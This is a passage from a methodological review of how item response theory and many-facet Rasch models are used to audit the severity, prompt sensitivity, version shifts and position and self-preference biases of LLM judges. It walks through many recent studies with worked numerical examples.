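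The two scales have different zero points, so the researchers lined them up on the sentiment question. If the models treat that question differently from people, the other nine questions will all appear shifted by the same amount. The spacing between questions doesn't depend on which question they used.

Most questions offered five answers, such as "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". On a working scale, each step up has a higher threshold, meaning that it takes a more hateful comment than the step before. For the questions on dehumanizing, violence and genocide, the models' thresholds were out of order, so at least one of the answers between the two extremes was never the most likely choice, however hateful the comment. The models still agreed with each other fairly well about violence, with an alpha of 0.76 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), so measuring agreement didn't reveal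 the problem. People seem to have had similar trouble, because the version of the scale for people merges the five answers to each of these three questions into two. The disordered thresholds are a reason to change the questions, but they don't show that models use them differently from people.

Next, Sachdeva and Boudol fixed the comments' scores and the questions' difficulties at the values estimated from human ratings. They then estimated each model's severity on 70 comments that each had more than 200 human ratings. Here, a more severe rater is less likely to rate a comment as hateful. All nine models were less severe than the median person. In a wider set of 33 models, more capable models tended to be more severe, with a correlation of 0.52.

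The study then let each model's severity vary from question to question. Of the 90 adjustments (one per question for each of nine models), 30 were statistically significant. Chance would produce about nine at the study's loosest threshold, 10%. All nine models were more likely to answer yes to the direct question about hate speech than their overall severity predicted, and they were generally less likely than predicted to do so on the three most severe questions. Correcting only for each model's overall severity would therefore leave errors in opposite directions on different questions.

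### Severity that depends on the condition

*Differential rater functioning* is a change in a rater's severity that depends on whose work it is rating or under what condition. The many-facet Rasch model can include it as an extra term:

log(P_k / P_(k−1)) = θ − δ − α − τ_k − β_m

Here β_m is the judge's extra severity under condition m. If β is 0.5 for letters by second-language writers, the judge's odds of giving such a letter any particular score rather than the one just below it are 0.61 times the odds for an equally good letter by someone else. An analyst can estimate β directly, or estimate the judge's severity separately under each condition and compare the results.

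Sachdeva and Boudol tested whether question order affects models' severity by reversing the prompt, so that the question about mass killing came first and the one about sentiment came last. Most models became more severe, and the change was statistically significant in the four that scored lowest on a general index of capability. For GPT-OSS 120B, the odds of choosing the next more hateful answer were 1.84 times as high in the original order as in the reversed one. With only 70 comments, the study could have missed smaller effects in the stronger models. Asking each question in a separate call changed most models' severity by less than 0.2 logits, but MiniMax M2.5's by 0.63.

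To test for bias by the target of a comment, they used the 5,990 comments to estimate β for each combination of 14 identity groups and nine models. Of these 126 terms, 82 were significant. All nine models were more likely to rate comments about Muslims as hateful than the human scale predicted, and most were less likely to rate comments about gay people as hateful. For comments about Black people, the more capable models were generally less likely than predicted to give a hateful rating, while the less capable models were all more likely to.

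The study compares all nine models with the same human scores, which may be biased themselves. If people underrated the hatefulness of comments about Muslims, all nine models would look oversensitive. Nine significant terms for one group may therefore reflect a single bias in the human ratings. The split over comments about Black people is better evidence of a difference between models, since an error in the human scores would shift all nine models' results in the same direction. With so many ratings, even small differences can be statistically significant.

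### When only the prompt changes

In *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, where prompt wordings are the items, Choi, Park and colleagues used the *graded response model*, a relative of the pass-or-fail model for scores with several levels:

P(score of at least k) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a_p(θ − β_pk)))

Each wording p has its own slope a_p and its own threshold β_pk for each score k, but a given piece of work has the same quality θ under every wording. Seven judges scored summaries, chatbot replies and images on 20 criteria in all, under the original prompt and three slightly altered versions. The researchers calculated four measures:

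- *Prompt consistency* looks at how widely quality varies among pieces of work that receive the same score, and measures how much this spread changes from one wording to another. Below 0.1 is acceptable.
- *Marginal reliability* is the share of the variance in the quality estimates that isn't estimation error. Above 0.7 is acceptable.
- The *discrimination ratio* takes the distance in estimated quality between the work a judge scores highest and the work it scores lowest, and divides it by the same distance for people.
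- The *Wasserstein distance* measures how far the judge's quality estimates would have to move to have the same distribution as people's.

No judge met both cut-offs on every criterion. GPT-4o met them on 6 of the 20 criteria and Qwen3-30B on none. On summaries, GPT-4o's prompt consistency was 0.05 or 0.06 for relevance, factual consistency and fluency, but 0.29 for coherence. On images, every judge failed the prompt consistency cut-off, with values from 0.16 to 1.32, although marginal reliability was high (0.80 to 0.96).

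Detailed instructions and step-by-step reasoning helped some judges and harmed others. GPT-4o's figure for how natural a reply sounded improved from 0.28 to 0.01, while Llama 4 Scout's figure for coherence worsened from 0.33 to 0.53. Corsi, Marcoci and colleagues, in *Prompt Sensitivity in LLM-Based Essay Scoring is Model-Specific*, report that the effect of a prompt also depends on the model when scoring essays, and *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (2026) reports the same for judging in several languages. A prompt tested on one judge may therefore need testing again on another.

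Comparing the judges with people revealed two kinds of disagreement. On summaries, quality estimates from the judges rose with human scores, so both seemed to be measuring the same thing on differently stretched scales. On some image tasks, the correlations with human scores were close to zero. Choi and colleagues conclude that the judges may be assessing something else there, which rescaling cannot fix. Discrimination ratios were above 1 almost everywhere and reached 4.40 for GPT-4o on image quality, but a judge that keeps its top and bottom scores for rare cases would also have a high ratio.

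None of the four measures is good at detecting a change in a judge's severity. Suppose typing errors in the prompt make a judge one point stricter about everything. The pieces of work that share a score are still about as similar as before, so the prompt consistency figure barely changes. The Wasserstein distance also misses most of the change, because the model puts each judge's quality estimates on a scale with an average of about zero. A constant increase in severity therefore mostly ends up in the thresholds, which the distance ignores. An auditor who wants to know whether a wording makes a judge stricter should compare the thresholds directly.

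Zhu's objection to the reliability cut-off also applies here. Every judge fell below the cut-off when rating whether chatbot replies were understandable (0.34 to 0.53), but this may only be because almost all the replies were understandable.

### When the prompt also changes ability

PrismEval, a method from the thesis *Measurement Non-invariance in Complex Psychometric Systems*, treats 6,005 prompts as groups instead of items. The data come from *DOVE* (Habba, Arviv and colleagues, 2025), a collection made by giving models benchmark questions with different separators, answer labels and instructions. The thesis analyses five models with downloadable weights as test takers rather than judges.

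Changing the prompt can make a question harder and also make the model less capable. DIF analysis normally compares test takers of equal ability, which is difficult when the groups are defined by prompt and the prompt itself changes ability. PrismEval estimates the average effect of each prompt feature and treats the remaining shifts on individual questions as random. Scores depended strongly on the prompt, and some models were more sensitive than others. A few tasks became unusually hard or easy under particular prompts, which the thesis attributes to ambiguity in the tasks.

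Rewording a judge's prompt doesn't change the quality of the letters, but it can change the judge's severity and its ability to tell good letters from bad ones. Suppose half the letters are strong, and under the original wording the judge passes 80% of the strong letters and 30% of the weak ones, or 55% overall. Under a second wording it passes 70% and 20%. The overall rate has fallen to 45%, but the strong and weak letters are still 2.2 logits apart, so the judge has only become stricter, and calibration can correct that. Under a third wording it passes 70% and 40%. The overall rate is still 55%, but the judge has become worse at telling strong letters from weak ones, and adjusting the pass mark can't correct that. An auditor needs some letters of known quality to distinguish these cases.

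### When a new version replaces the judge

Sunkavalli's essay audit found that new versions shift severity in no consistent direction. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, examined what else changes between versions. They had old and new versions of three models score 348 machine-learning research proposals under the same prompt. The proposals were derived from conference submissions, and reviewers' scores were available for them. The table excludes the 48 proposals used as anchors. Rank agreement is Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones.

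| Replacement | Change in average score, in standard deviations | Rank agreement between versions | Share of the top 30% that changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | 0.33 more lenient | 0.61 | 37% |
| Gemma 3 to 4 | 0.11 stricter (not significant) | 0.51 | 39% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2 | 0.45 more lenient | 0.18 | 59% |

Some of this turnover is random, because running the same version twice also changes the top 30%. Changing the version added 12 percentage points of turnover for Qwen, 35 for Gemma and 14 for Mistral. Giving both versions the same background facts hardly changed the gap between them, so it probably wasn't due only to differences in the versions' factual knowledge.

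Mistral's new version gave 93% of the proposals the same score, a problem that the change in its average does not reveal. Its scores no longer distinguished sound proposals from flawed ones, although it still wrote specific comments on each proposal and the number of defects it listed still separated the two groups. Rewording the prompt restored some of the variation in scores. The same version did not have this problem on a set of code reviews, so a judge that passes a check on one kind of work may still fail on another.

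Gemma's small average change is misleading for a different reason: it combines two shifts that mostly cancel out. The new version was stricter by 0.80 standard deviations on proposals that reviewers had rated weak, and more lenient by 0.43 on strong ones. In the factor model this looks like a larger loading, and the new version did separate sound from flawed proposals much better. But a larger loading alone would not have changed the order of the proposals, and the order changed by more than randomness explains, so the new version probably also weighs some aspects of a proposal differently.

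Calibration could therefore correct only part of the gap. With at least 40 proposals for calibration, a straight-line adjustment typically removed about 80% of Qwen's average shift. But for both Qwen and Gemma, even a line fitted to all the proposals explained less than 8% of the gap's variation across proposals.

Zhang and Yang recommend making about 200 test calls on anchor proposals before using a new judge. They advise against using it if more than half the scores are identical, or if the scores barely separate sound proposals from flawed ones. If the ranking of the proposals has changed by more than it does between two runs of the same version, they advise rescoring everything with the new judge or keeping the old one. If only the average has moved, calibration is enough. They set these cut-offs after seeing much of their data, but applied them unchanged to two later replacements. Under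 these rules, the move from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 needed only calibration, which reduced disagreements about which proposals cleared the threshold from 33% to 19%.

Accuracy is a poor substitute for these checks. Two judges with similar accuracy can make different mistakes, so their scores aren't necessarily interchangeable. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) compared judges on four sets of work with known verdicts. Moving from the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 to the 4-billion version raised accuracy on one set from 46% to 62%. Further increases in size and successive MiniMax releases brought no reliable gain, and no judge was best on all four sets.

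### Errors in different places

Judges can also differ from people in the error term e. In their study of news summaries, Cong and colleagues found that people and AI judges are erratic on different cases. They also broke the results down by trait. They called a score hard for a group if the group's ratings were further from the many-facet model's predictions than that group's median distance.

| Trait | Hard for people | Hard for models |
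|---|---|---|
| Factual consistency with the article | 50.8% | 74.7% |
| Coherence | 57.3% | 34.8% |
| Relevance | 43.0% | 41.6% |
| Fluency | 48.9% | 48.9% |

A judge's score for factual consistency is therefore less trustworthy than its score for coherence, even if both have the same average and scale. Cong and colleagues suggest that checking facts against a source is especially hard for models. The models tested were all small, so stronger judges may do better.

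They also tried to predict which cases would be easy for people but hard for models, using features such as length and the number of digits. Given one such case and one other, the predictor picked the right one about 63% of the time (72% for relevance), compared with 50% for guessing. The predictor could help a company decide which scores to send to a human reviewer, but it would still miss many of these cases.

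### A human scale or one built for models?

One response is to anchor judges to a scale that has already been tested on people, as Sachdeva and Boudol did. A score then has an established meaning, and any departure from it is visible. But this method treats every departure as the model's error, even where people are wrong or a question has a different meaning for a model.

The alternative is to build tests for models from the start, as Sühr and colleagues argue for when models are the subjects of a test. Contreras (2026) tried this in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, writing 300 questions about behavior typical of chatbots, such as refusing harmless requests, and having 25 models answer each one 30 times. The answers formed five traits with excellent internal consistency (0.93 or higher). But the models' self-descriptions had an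 average correlation of only 0.09 with 151 people's ratings of their behavior, while AI judges' ratings of the same behavior had a correlation of 0.51 with people's. On one trait, responsiveness, the self-descriptions correlated more strongly with the AI judges' ratings (0.53) than with people's (0.18). With 25 models, that difference is only just significant, and Contreras treats it as suggestive.

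These were questionnaires for models, not rubrics for judges, but a scale built only from judges' scores could fail in the same way. Judges often agree because they make the same mistakes, so high agreement can make a poor scale look good. In the hate-speech study, the models agreed with each other more than people did on nine of the ten questions, which makes the models-only scale look better than the human one. Agreement with human labels can mislead too. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, reproduced 55% to 67% of the labels in five public datasets using only the surface form of the answers. They propose testing a judge by editing the work it scores. Its verdict should stay the same after an edit that doesn't affect quality, and change after a small edit that does. People must agree on what each edit does, but the test doesn't need a complete human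 scale.

The evidence favors using as anchors only the questions that work the same way for people and models, and letting the others differ. Psychometricians call this *partial invariance*. In the hate-speech study, the questions about sentiment, respect, insults and attacks could link models' scores to people's, while the questions about dehumanizing, violence and genocide would be reworded or given separate difficulties for models. This approach requires at least some shared questions, and there may be none for the image tasks on which judges' scores were unrelated to people's.

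## What can answers be matched on when nobody knows their true quality?

Every test for item bias has to match answers on quality, but nobody can observe quality, so an auditor needs a stand-in. The auditor can use the judge's own total score, scores from people, whether an answer is objectively correct, or a level of quality deliberately built into the answer. A bad stand-in can hide a judge's bias or make a fair judge look biased.

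### The judge's own total

The judge's total over all the rubric lines costs nothing extra and exists for every answer. But a total can't reveal a penalty that all the lines share, as the Rasch model shows once it has a term for the group:

logit P(pass) = θ − δ_i − γ_ig

Here γ_ig is the extra difficulty of line i for group g. Take any constant c, add it to γ on every line for second-language writers, and add it to θ for every letter they wrote. The result is

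(θ + c) − δ_i − (γ_ig + c) = θ − δ_i − γ_ig

so every pass rate stays the same, whether a harsh judge marked good letters or a fair judge marked weaker ones.

A judge might score letters on a rubric of ten lines, each with a difficulty of 0.5, and make every line 0.5 logits harder for second-language writers. A second-language letter with a quality of 1.5 would then pass 6.2 lines on average, while an equally good first-language letter would pass 7.3. A first-language letter that passes 6.2 lines on average would have a quality of only 1.0. An auditor who matches letters on total score would therefore compare second-language letters with worse first-language ones, find the same pass rate on every line, and wrongly conclude that the judge is unbiased.

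Matching on the total can still reveal differences between lines. If five lines are one logit harder for second-language writers and the other five are fair, the auditor will see a one-logit difference between the two sets. However, the same verdicts fit a judge that is fair on the first five lines and gives these writers a one-logit bonus on the rest. The auditor chooses between these readings by choosing the anchor lines, since purification works from the same verdicts and can't tell which reading is right.

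More elaborate estimates of quality have a similar problem. *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?* (2026) looked for DIF between families of language models on benchmarks, matching the models on abilities estimated from their answers. It estimated ability in two ways and acknowledges that neither is guaranteed to adjust fully for differences in capability.

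Settling this requires information from outside the judge's verdicts, such as a line known to be fair or an independent measure of the letters' quality. In the hate-speech study, Sachdeva and Boudol used human ratings.

### Scores from people

Answers can be matched on teachers' scores, which don't contain the judge's penalty. If the judge is 0.5 logits harsher on second-language writers on every rubric line, the gap will therefore show on every line. Teachers' scores can also be used for open-ended writing, which has no answer key. But if the teachers mark second-language writers down as much as the judge does, matching on their scores hides the bias. If the teachers mark these writers down more than the judge does, the judge will seem to favor second-language writers.

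People and AI judges may also spread their scores differently. Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues criticize earlier studies of whether judges favor their own output, because those studies assume that human and AI scores follow the same distribution. For example, a judge might ignore who wrote a letter but use a narrower range of the 1-to-5 scale than the teachers do, giving 2.5 where they give 2 and 3.5 where they give 4. Subtracting the teachers' scores from the judge's then gives +0.5 for weak letters and -0.5 for strong ones, so a group with more weak letters appears to be favored. Comparing the groups separately at each level of the teachers' scores avoids this mistake.

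When a person and a judge disagree, the scores alone don't show who is wrong. In *A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code* (2026), one person and an AI judge scored 20 pairs of programs. Each pair contained raw code that software had reconstructed from a finished program and a version tidied by a language model. Their scores had a rank correlation of 0.77, but the gap between the judge's scores for raw and tidied code was 2.8 times as large as the person's. Almost all the disagreement was about the raw code, and at least one of them must have been wrong about it.

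Ratings from other language models are cheaper than human ratings but are weaker evidence of quality. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) used raters from two model families and notes that they could agree and still both be wrong by any amount.

Since human scoring is expensive, auditors often have people score a sample, measure the judge's errors on it and assume the same error rates elsewhere. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) argues that this is unsafe in general, because a judge's error rates can depend on the material it scores. An auditor who measured errors only on first-language letters and applied the correction to everyone would miss the bias being tested for, so the sample needs enough letters from each group.

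### Regression to the mean

Human scores contain random error, so grouping work by those scores can make an accurate judge look biased. Suppose a teacher's marks for a set of letters average 600 out of 1,000, and 60% of their variance reflects real quality. Letters that got 800 are good, but many were also lucky, so their average quality is 600 + 0.6 × 200 = 720. A flawless judge gives them 720 on average, 80 points less than the teacher did. Letters that got 400 have an average quality of 480, so the same judge gives them 80 points more than the teacher did. The judge therefore appears to overrate weak writers and underrate strong ones, even though its scores are correct.

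Sunkavalli found this pattern in the Portuguese essays, where the judges averaged 62 points above the human score on the weakest fifth and 216 points below it on the strongest fifth. Each essay had only one human score, so these differences reflect regression to the mean as well as any real compression of the scale.

The English essays had two sets of human scores, so Sunkavalli could run a better check by sorting the essays by the first rater's score and measuring the judges against the second rater's. In the example, letters that got 800 from one teacher would average about 720 from another. A flawless judge would also average about 720, so it would show no gap. The check works only if the two raters' errors are independent.

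The apparent compression remained on two of the four sets of essays. On both, all 11 judges became harsher relative to the second rater as the essays improved. The median slope was −0.72 points on one set, scored on a scale spanning 5 points, and −3.28 on the other, scored on a scale spanning 12. The slope between the two human raters had the opposite sign on these sets, so regression to the mean is not a plausible explanation. The compression disappeared on the third set and reversed on the fourth, which consisted of long narratives and had a median slope of +2.04 on a scale spanning 25. So judges sometimes treat strong and weak work differently, but the direction depends on the material. Sunkavalli regards the Portuguese figures as upper bounds.

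Where the compression is real, it can look like group bias, because a group with weaker essays gains on average even if the judge's scores don't depend on who wrote them.

Random error also leaves groups imperfectly matched, which is the problem that SIBTEST's correction addresses. If a share ρ of the variance within each group reflects real quality, letters with the same score still differ in quality by

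(1 − ρ) × (the difference between the groups' averages)

When ρ is 0.6, matching on the teacher's marks removes only 60% of a real difference between the groups, and the remaining 40% looks like bias in the judge.

### When human raters barely agree

Some human scores are far noisier than that. Hardy (2025), in *All that Glitters*, studied ratings of mathematics lessons in American elementary schools. The 63 raters had backgrounds in mathematics, passed a certification exam and attended regular meetings to keep their standards aligned. Even so, the correlations between raters ranged from 0.19 to 0.47, depending on the aspect of teaching. Across all aspects, the generalizability coefficient, which measures how well ratings reflect lasting differences between teachers, was 0.114. By the formula above, matching teachers on a score this unreliable would remove about 11% of a real difference between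 two groups.

Hardy compared the human ratings with those of two kinds of model, which worked from transcripts: GPT models with three different prompts, from a 2023 study, and smaller models that Hardy had trained on classroom transcripts. A low correlation between people and a model can mean that both are noisy or that they respond to different things. To separate these explanations, Hardy divided the correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities:

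implied correlation = observed correlation / √(ρ_people × ρ_model)

On questioning and reasoning by pupils, the human ratings had a reliability of 0.14 and the trained models' ratings had a reliability of 0.09. Correcting for this means dividing the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities, about 0.112, so even an observed correlation of 0.10 would imply an underlying correlation of about 0.89. Hardy took the two scores from different lessons by the same teacher so that quirks of a single lesson couldn't make them agree.

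The implied correlations with people were mostly 1.0 for the trained models and low for the GPT models. This suggests that the GPT models were responding to something else, not just being noisy. But dividing by a small, uncertain number gives an unstable result. Hardy also warns that an implied correlation of 1.0 may mean only that the errors weren't random.

Hardy's other main tool is the *hierarchical rater model*. It treats the correct rating ξ (xi) as unknown and estimates it together with each rater's habits. The chance that a rater gives a score of k is proportional to

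exp(−(k − ξ − φ)² / (2ψ²))

where φ is the rater's bias and ψ is the rater's inconsistency. If the correct rating is 2 on a scale from 1 to 3, a rater with a φ of −0.5 and a ψ of 0.5 gives a 1 or a 2 about equally often and almost never a 3. To test for racial bias, Hardy let φ differ between Black and white teachers. A fair rater has the same φ for both. The GPT models did worse than the human raters on this test for three of the four aspects of teaching that Hardy compared, and the result for the fourth was unclear.

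The model estimates the correct rating from the raters' scores, so the identification limit still applies. If all the raters share a bias, the estimate depends on what the analyst assumes about the two groups' average quality. The evidence is much better when one rater is harsher on a group than the others are.

### Work with several reasonable scores

Raters can also disagree without anyone making a mistake. A pupil's letter might say only that "everybody knows the crossing is dangerous", and a teacher could reasonably pass or fail it on the criterion "gives at least one reason". Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, point out that most studies make raters choose one score for such cases. If teachers tend to pass such letters and the AI judge tends to fail them, the study counts the judge's verdicts as errors, even though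 both might accept either verdict.

One proposal is to ask raters for a *response set*, meaning every score they consider reasonable. The accompanying statistical model separates three sources of variation: real differences in interpretation, mistakes, and the way raters choose when allowed only one score. In experiments with 11 rating tasks and eight commercial models, judges selected for their agreement with single scores performed up to 30% worse than judges selected using response sets.

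Matching on teachers' pass decisions can also mislead when teachers treat borderline work differently across groups. Suppose each group has 100 letters, of which 60 clearly pass and 40 are borderline. Teachers pass 10 of the borderline letters by first-language writers and, to be kind, 30 of those by second-language writers. A judge that treats the groups alike passes all the clear cases and half of the borderline ones in each group. Among the letters that teachers passed, it passes 65 of 70 first-language letters (93%) and 75 of 90 second-language letters (83%). The ten-point gap comes entirely from the teachers' kindness to second-language writers. With response sets, the auditor could match the borderline letters separately, and the gap would disappear.

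### Answers with a checkable result

For an arithmetic problem or a multiple-choice question, the auditor can match answers on whether they are correct. This needs no rater and scales to thousands of answers. The method appeals to researchers who study judges' preference for their own output because, on open-ended tasks, a judge may prefer its own answers because they are better (*Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves*, 2025).

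Matching on correctness doesn't work for tasks with no single correct answer, such as writing a letter to the council. Even where it does work, it sorts answers into only two levels, although correct answers differ in how much they explain and wrong answers in how plausible they are. Suppose an unbiased judge accepts 50% of wrong answers to hard questions and 10% of wrong answers to easy ones. If 80% of a strong chatbot's wrong answers are to hard questions, the judge accepts 42% of its wrong answers. If the share is 40% for a weaker chatbot, the judge accepts 26%. Matching on correctness alone would falsely suggest a 16-point bias towards the stronger chatbot.

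*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) found that judges' apparent preference for their own answers is concentrated on tasks the judges themselves fail. An auditor should therefore compare answers to the same question, or at least to questions that are equally hard for the judge.

### Answers built to a known quality

An auditor can also write the answers or edit existing ones, as Chen and colleagues suggest. In *LLM Judges Have Dark Current*, Usami, Hara and colleagues (2026) propose testing judges on answers that differ in surface features but not in quality, and on a "ladder" of answers at controlled levels of quality.

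Comparing answers of equal quality avoids the identification limit. Suppose two versions of a letter are equally good, but only one has typical second-language phrasing. Their quality, θ, is the same and cancels out, so the difference in log-odds on each line is the penalty for that phrasing. For the judge with ten biased lines, the penalty would be 0.5 logits on every line.

The same logic applies when the auditor changes something other than the answer. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026) found that rewording the instructions seemed to change models' racial bias in rating job applications. When the analysis compared the same applications across wordings, the estimated effects were −0.01 and −0.02, with intervals that included zero. The original effect had come from a difference in the mix of applications.

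An auditor could also combine a small set of edited pairs with a large collection of real letters. The judge's verdicts on the real letters show how the penalty varies from line to line, but not its overall level. If the edited pairs show a penalty of 0.5 logits on one line, the auditor can calculate the penalties on the other nine. This assumes that the judge reacts to the edits as it does to real second-language writing, which may include features that the auditor didn't think to imitate.

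Constructed answers can also have defects that nobody notices. *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora* (2026) describes a set of Turkish and English answers in which a length setting cut one model's deliberately false answers to a few words. These shortened answers produced a statistically robust 32-point effect that had nothing to do with how judges treat the two languages. Someone has to read a sample of the answers, or a program has to confirm that each edit did what the auditor intended.

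Answers of known quality help only if the judge can tell them apart. In *The Judge is Part of the Experiment*, Guerra, Qu and Hu (2026) studied whether judges rate an answer differently when they can see what other participants in a discussion said. They anchored their quality scale by setting the correct answer to each benchmark question at +1.5 and a wrong answer at −1.5. They then checked how four small open models rated these anchors from 1 to 5.

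| | Average for correct answers | Average for wrong answers | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge doesn't see the correct answer | 3.91 | 2.32 | 1.59 |
| Judge sees the correct answer | 4.90 | 1.60 | 3.30 |

When the judges didn't have the correct answer, they gave a 4 or 5 to only 73.3% of correct answers, compared with 97.5% when they did. The usual checks on the statistical model found no problem, because they test whether the estimates are stable, not whether the scale measures quality.

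Guerra and colleagues fixed the scale using ratings from judges that saw the correct answer, but the judges rated the experiment's other answers without it. A difference in quality that came to 3.30 points in calibration came to about half that in use, so the study may understate real differences between answers. The four judges had only 7 to 9 billion parameters, and stronger ones may separate the anchors better. Measuring the separation for each group is useful in a bias audit, because a judge that separates good letters from bad ones by 1.6 points for first-language writers but by 0.8 for second-language writers has non-uniform DIF, even if the two groups' average scores are equal.

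### The ends of the scale

Auditors often compare two differences. *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (2026) tested whether reviewers who use language models rate papers more favorably when the authors also used them. For each paper with both human and LLM-assisted reviews, the study subtracted the average human rating from the average LLM-assisted rating, so each paper was its own match. This difference averaged 0.340 for LLM-assisted papers and 0.244 for the others. The gap of 0.096 is weak evidence of favoritism (p = 0.058).

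A scale with a top score can create such a gap where none exists. Suppose a judge adds one point to any letter with a tidy layout. Second-language letters all get a 3 without it and a 4 with it. Of the first-language letters, 40% get a 4 without it and 60% get a 5, for an average of 4.6. With the tidy layout they all get a 5, because the judge can't give a 6, so their average rises by only 0.4. The judge seems to reward layout 0.6 points more in second-language letters, although it applies the same one-point bonus to every letter. A top score also makes matching less accurate, because letters that all got a 5 from teachers may differ widely in quality.

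A judge that rarely uses the bottom of the scale can cause a similar problem. *CoMPASS* (2026), a benchmark of how far chatbots encourage users to treat them as companions, compared test conversations with control conversations. Two judges ranked the chatbots almost identically, with a correlation of 0.98. But one of them rarely gave a 0, so its average for the control conversations was 1.21, compared with 0.29 for the other judge. This left less room for the test conversations to score higher. They scored lower than the control conversations in 8 of 24 comparisons with this judge and in only one with the other.

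Looking at work well below the top score can help check for a ceiling effect. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) tested whether seeing an earlier score changes the score a judge gives. Scores fell more when the original score was closer to the top score of 5, which suggested a ceiling effect. But they also fell by 0.23 points on average for work away from the ceiling, so the ceiling can't be the whole explanation. Regression to the mean may also explain part of the pattern, because an original score that was too high by chance is closer to 5 and more likely to fall the next time.

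A *Tobit model* treats a score at either end of the scale as a limit, so a top score of 5 means "5 or more", and estimates the effect on an underlying scale without ends. *The As-If Machine* (2026) applied it to a survey of people's attitudes where very few answers were at the maximum, and the estimate rose only from 0.12 to 0.13. In a second study, the intervention raised the share of people at the maximum by 7 to 11 percentage points, and the Tobit estimates were larger than the ordinary ones.

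An auditor can also compare the share of ratings at or below each score, as *Efficient Inference for Distributional Treatment Effects with Partially Observed Outcomes* (2026) does. The results don't depend on whether the step from 4 to 5 is as large as the step from 2 to 3, and they can reveal changes that an average hides. But a share can't go below 0% or above 100%, so a comparison of two differences can still mislead. The many-facet Rasch model handles this better because it works in logits, which have no upper or lower limit. If nearly every letter has the top score, no model can recover the difference, and the auditor needs harder rubric lines or a longer scale.

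## Do preferences for position, length and a judge's own output survive a fair comparison?

The best-known complaints about AI judges are that they prefer answers in a certain position, longer answers, and answers written by themselves or a related model. Each complaint compares two groups of answers, so a raw preference may reflect a real difference in quality (impact), bias, or both. *Toward robust LLM-based judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) defines bias much as psychometricians would, as a systematic change in the verdict when only something irrelevant to quality has changed. It distinguishes bias from ordinary error, such as accepting 7 as the square root of 36, which doesn't show a preference for any kind of answer.

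| Preference | Groups compared | What has to stay fixed | How good the match can be |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position | The same answer shown first and shown second | Both answers | Exact, by swapping the order |
| Length | Longer and shorter answers | Useful content | Exact only if the extra words add nothing |
| Own family | Answers from related and unrelated models | The answers | Exact, by changing the judge, but judges may value different things |
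| Authorship label | The same answer labelled as the judge's own and as another model's | The answer | Exact |

### Position

If a judge picks the first of two answers 78% of the time, the better answer may have come first more often. Testing each pair in both orders rules this out, because each answer then appears first as often as it appears second.

In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had judges from four families of open models (Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5) compare answers to 194 prompts. Every judge saw every pair of answers in both orders, which gave 9,312 verdicts. The answer shown first won 77.8% of the time, and the winner changed when the order was swapped in 55.4% of pairs. This reversal rate was 42.1% for Qwen, 47.3% for Llama, 53.4% for Yi and 78.8% for Gemma.

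Random error can't explain a rate above 50%. If a judge picks its preferred answer with probability p each time, whatever the order, its two verdicts disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), which is at most 50%. If it instead ignores the content and picks the first answer with probability q, they disagree with probability q² + (1 − q)², which is at least 50%. Gemma's 78.8% fits a q of about 0.88. The rates for Qwen and Llama are below 50%, so they could come from random error, a mild preference for one position, or both.

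The direction of the reversals is a more sensitive test. When the same two answers are shown in both orders, a judge with no position bias should pick whichever comes first both times about as often as it picks whichever comes second both times. *BayesJudge* (2026) counted both outcomes for three judges comparing news summaries.

| Judge | Picked the first answer twice | Picked the second answer twice | Ratio |
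|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 38 | 68 | 1.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 27 | 273 | 10 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1 | 794 | 794 |

If each pair is treated as its own band, this ratio is the Mantel-Haenszel odds ratio. DeepSeek's ratio of 1.8 converts to a delta with an absolute value of about 1.4, which ETS would class as intermediate. However, *BayesJudge* calls the effect negligible based on its own statistical model.

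These three judges favored the second answer, while the judges in the family study favored the first, so no single correction suits every judge. Newer models also show order effects. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a benchmark on advertising in chatbot answers, estimated these effects for eight judges. Only GPT-5.4 had no clear effect in either of the benchmark's two conditions, and most of the others tended to favor the answer presented as Version B.

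Position bias is unfair to a chatbot only if its answers appear in one position more often than the other. Suppose half of a judge's verdicts go to the first answer regardless of quality, and in the other half the stronger of two chatbots wins 70% of the time. The stronger chatbot then wins 85% of comparisons when it always comes first and 35% when it always comes second. With balanced orders it wins 60%, so the ranking is correct but the gap is too small.

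The order can also matter when a judge scores answers on a rubric. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) ranked the answers to each prompt under a fixed order and under balanced orders, and the top answer changed on 15% to 41% of prompts. With GPT-OSS-120B, the judge with the least position bias on average, the top answer still changed on 21% to 38% of prompts. Some of these changes would probably also occur between two runs in the same order.

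### Two identical answers

A judge that is allowed to declare a tie should do so when both answers are the same text. Usami and colleagues tested this on 102 answers from RewardBench 2, a public benchmark for reward models. They used four judges, each with a neutral instruction and a stricter one that required more evidence before naming a winner. In seven of the eight combinations, the judge never picked a winner. GPT-OSS-120B with the neutral instruction picked one in 2 of 102 cases. Zero out of 102 is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 2.9%. A later test of another judge on 485 answers also found no such choices, for which the corresponding limit is about 0.6%.

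A judge that calls a tie on identical texts can still follow position when the texts differ. Llama 3.1 8B declared a tie on all 40 identical pairs, but when Usami and colleagues gave it 60 pairs of differently worded answers that met the same requirements, it picked the same position in both orders on 58 of them.

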